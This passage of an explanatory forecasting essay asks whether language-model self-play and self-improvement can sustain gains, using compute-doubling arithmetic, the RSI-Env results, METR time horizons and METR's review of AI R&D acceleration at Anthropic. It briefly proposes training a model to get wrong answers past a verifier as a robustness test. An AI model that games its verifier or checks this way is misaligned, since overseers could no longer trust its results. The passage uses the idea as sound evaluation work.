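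Forecasters can summarise the variety of questions as an effective number of topics, 1/Σ p², where p is now each topic's share of the questions. Four equally common topics give 4. If one topic takes 70 per cent and the other three take 10 per cent each, the figure is 1.9. The count should cover all earlier rounds as well as the latest, or a proposer that cycles through old topics will look varied. The result depends on how the topics are defined, and R-Zero's measure of repetition failed on this point. The measure also counts nonsense questions as variety, and even real variety may add little skill, as with Prism.

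Outsiders rarely see these four measurements for a leading company's models, but they can often reconstruct them for academic systems, as other groups did for R-Zero.

### What scores and contests add

The gain per doubling is the rise in a held-out score divided by the number of times compute has doubled. A run whose score rises from 50 to 56 per cent while its compute grows from 1,000 to 8,000 processor-hours (three doublings) has gained 2 points per doubling.

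Each doubling takes as much compute as all the training before it, so a constant gain per doubling means diminishing returns. A run that gained 1 point every 1,000 hours would gain 1 point between 1,000 and 2,000 hours, 2 points in the next doubling and 4 in the one after. Under the strict definition, gains are sustained only if the gain per doubling grows. Progress at a constant 2 points per doubling could still look steady over the years, but only if developers kept doubling their compute at regular intervals.

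Small gains are also hard to detect. On a test of 1,000 problems, the difference between two scores near 50 per cent has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, so a gain of 2 points per doubling takes around three doublings to stand out. Scores close to the test's maximum and reports that cover only the best version can also distort this measure.

A forecaster can fit the S-shaped curve from the SGS experiment to the first half of a run, then to three quarters, then to all of it, and compare the estimated ceilings. Ceilings of 60, 65 and 70 per cent would mean that results keep exceeding earlier projections, while 66, 67 and 67 would suggest a real limit for that set-up. SGS looks closer to the second case, since the last part of its data barely changed the estimate. Bailey and colleagues left the first 100,000 attempts out of the fit because the rapid gains at the start would have distorted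 it.

Fitting an S-shaped curve to estimate where progress will level off doesn't work until progress has begun to slow. The evaluator METR doesn't fit such curves to its own measurements of AI progress. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, with no slowdown yet visible, small differences in the data could produce very different ceilings.

When versions of a system compete, a table of results for every pair shows whether the newest version beats all the earlier ones or only its predecessor. Ten versions form 45 pairs, so 200 games per pair means 9,000 games. For a proposer and solver, a similar table can record how every saved solver does on the problems from every round. If new solvers fail problems that old ones solved, the system is forgetting. If an early solver finds the tenth round's problems no harder than the third's, the proposer has probably stopped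 raising the difficulty.

A table of results between versions can't reveal weaknesses that none of them exploits, as the attacks on superhuman Go programs showed. A further test is to freeze the newest version and train an adversary against it on a fixed budget, such as 5 per cent of the original training compute. If the adversary fails, a better one might still succeed. In mathematics and programming, the equivalent test is to train a model to get wrong answers past the verifier.

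Transfer takes the longest to measure, because it requires a trained model and subject areas that were not used to train it or to choose which version to keep. Transfer is also easy to overstate without a control model rewarded only for format.

### Letting a system choose how to improve

*RSI-Env* (2026) tests self-directed improvement more directly, in an environment where AI agents try to improve themselves. It is broader than self-play because the agents don't have to learn from problems they set. In some runs, the agents' only goal was to become more capable in general. In others, the goal was to improve one kind of skill: reasoning, knowledge or agentic work (carrying out tasks with software tools). In a further version, the agents received feedback from the benchmarks.

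The table shows scores on a mathematics competition (AIME 2026), a test of command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1, three attempts per task) and a test of short factual questions (SimpleQA). The row for a named skill combines three separate runs. The instructions for each run named a skill to improve, and the run was scored on a test of that skill.

| Goal | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
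|---|---|---|---|
| Before improvement | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| General | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| A named skill | 53.3% | 14.6% | 88.0% |
| Benchmark feedback | 60.0% | 18.0% | 65.6% |

When the system was told to improve its reasoning, its AIME score did not change, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose to 69.2 per cent. When it was told to improve its knowledge, its score on GPQA Diamond fell to 53.0 per cent. With only a general goal, it got worse on two of the three tests in the table. With benchmark feedback, it achieved its best results in mathematics and command-line work, but its score on factual questions dropped by more than 16 points.

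Some of these changes are tiny. The largest gain on AIME is two problems, and naming the skill added two solved tasks on Terminal-Bench, out of 89 judging by the reported percentages. The large fall in factual accuracy is less likely to be due to chance. It suggests that a system improving itself towards one target can get worse at other tasks, which forecasters would miss if they tracked only the target. The results also fit the SGS experiment, where self-play stopped helping once the proposer no longer had access to the target problems.

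### Why broad measures do not isolate self-play

METR's time horizons are among the most widely followed measures of AI progress. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time each task takes a person. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or increase tenfold each year.

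Horizons could keep doubling at that pace even after self-play saturates, because developers also add compute, buy human-written training tasks and give models better tools. Conversely, a self-play system could keep getting better at proving theorems without affecting a measure based on software tasks.

The pattern of progress is only weak evidence of its cause. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Successful self-play would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written problems.

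One of METR's newer tasks, which asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, comes closer to the proposer's job. METR's staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation-design result suggests that models are worse at posing good questions than at answering them. It doesn't show that they make poor proposers, because designing an evaluation for professional researchers is much harder than writing an exercise for a solver.

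The horizon scale also has problems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time therefore need not mean a constant rate of progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the scale overstates what models can do in real work. At 80 per cent reliability, Naam's benchmark-based estimates of the horizon are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

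#### The assessment of Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. On a simple reading, the pace without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

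METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but this figure is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate uses scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The 1.4 figure could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that the company's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

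Even a precise estimate would provide little information about self-play. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He concludes that the labour link is much stronger than he had thought, but he only slightly changed his view on whether a shortage of compute for experiments will hold research back.

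Self-play would mainly strengthen the last link, by yielding more improvement for the same research effort. Davidson notes that some recent progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the speed-up should raise their estimate of this link instead. But reinforcement learning covers much more than self-play, and METR's public figures don't separate self-play from the rest.

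### Updating on a long run

Bayes' rule shows how far a single result should move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25 per cent chance that self-play can bring language models sustained gains. A team then reports a run that is still improving on held-out tests after 100 rounds. The forecaster thinks such a result would be 60 per cent likely if gains can be sustained and 15 per cent likely if they can't. The new probability is

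(0.25 × 0.60) / (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.15) = 0.57.

As an illustration, if a forecaster gives sustained gains a 25 per cent chance, and continued improvement in a run is four times as likely under sustained gains as under saturation, seeing that improvement raises the probability to about 57 per cent. Under the same assumptions, a run that stopped improving would lower it to about 14 per cent. The 200-round SGS run would not count as evidence of this kind, because its score came from the theorems it trained on.

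The calculation assumes that the forecaster would have heard about the run whatever its result. Suppose instead that ten teams each try a long run and only the successful ones publish. If gains can't be sustained, but each run has an independent 15 per cent chance of appearing to succeed anyway, the chance that at least one does is 80 per cent (1 − 0.85¹⁰). If gains can be sustained, at least one success is almost certain. Hearing of a success therefore raises the forecast only from 25 to 29 per cent, so a forecaster needs to know how many teams tried. The strongest evidence would come from a run that its team announced in advance, with the test and the number of rounds already fixed.

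Secrecy probably biases the record in the opposite direction, because a company that found a recipe for lasting self-play would have good reason not to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described its redactions as aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A working self-play method would fit that description.

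Outsiders also see the best models late or not at all. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one jump followed by progress at the old rate, but the company's unreleased models rule this out. Private evidence can also change an evaluator's judgement. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on a private version of the company's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

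The public record probably leaves out failures in universities and successes in companies. A published plateau is good evidence about the method tested. The leading laboratories would say little about self-play whether or not it was working, so their silence is weak evidence about self-play in general.

### Three questions with dates

A useful forecasting question has a threshold larger than the noise, and forecasters can resolve it from a public source. These three questions cover returns, transfer and acceleration.

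1. By 31 December 2027, will a public paper report a language-model self-play run of at least 100 rounds whose held-out score rises by at least 5 points between the halfway round and the last? The test must have at least 1,000 problems and be fixed before the run, and no new human-written problems may enter during it. The paper's own results settle the question, provided they cover every round tested and not just the best one.
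2. By 30 June 2028, will a public paper show that self-play on mathematics or code alone raises a model's average score in other subjects, such as law and medicine, by at least 5 points more than equal compute spent on existing human-written problems? The paper settles the question if its developers also release the models, so that others can repeat the test.
3. On 31 December 2027, will METR's latest published estimate of the doubling time for 50 per cent time horizons be below 3 months? METR's time-horizon page and its accompanying posts settle the question, which is void if METR publishes no new estimate in 2027.

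If the question about long runs resolves yes, that would be evidence that problems don't run out and that returns can hold up over many rounds. It should raise the forecast by less than the jump to 57 per cent, because several teams are likely to try. A no would lower the forecast only a little, since a company could have succeeded in private.

The importance of a successful run depends on whether the skills it builds transfer to other kinds of tasks. If models keep improving over long runs but their skills don't transfer, self-play will produce ever better theorem provers and programmers without driving general progress. Evidence of transfer would support the broader forecast, including the idea that practice on self-made problems could make a model better at AI research.

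The threshold for acceleration is set as a doubling time because horizons in hours are much less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. A fall from 3.6 months to below 3 would be too large for such choices of method to explain. The horizons themselves, however, could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times contain a systematic error.

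Thresholds in hours can be hard to judge, as a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered the forecast much too conservative. But the estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could hardly have settled whether the model's horizon had reached 24 hours. Kinniment and colleagues have since measured horizons of up to 27 hours, but they used a new set of harder tasks, so the results are difficult to compare with the original forecast.

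A doubling time below 3 months would be evidence that AI progress as a whole is accelerating, whatever the cause. It should barely change a forecast about self-play unless a long public run has also succeeded, or an evaluator with inside access reports how much of a company's training uses problems its models wrote.
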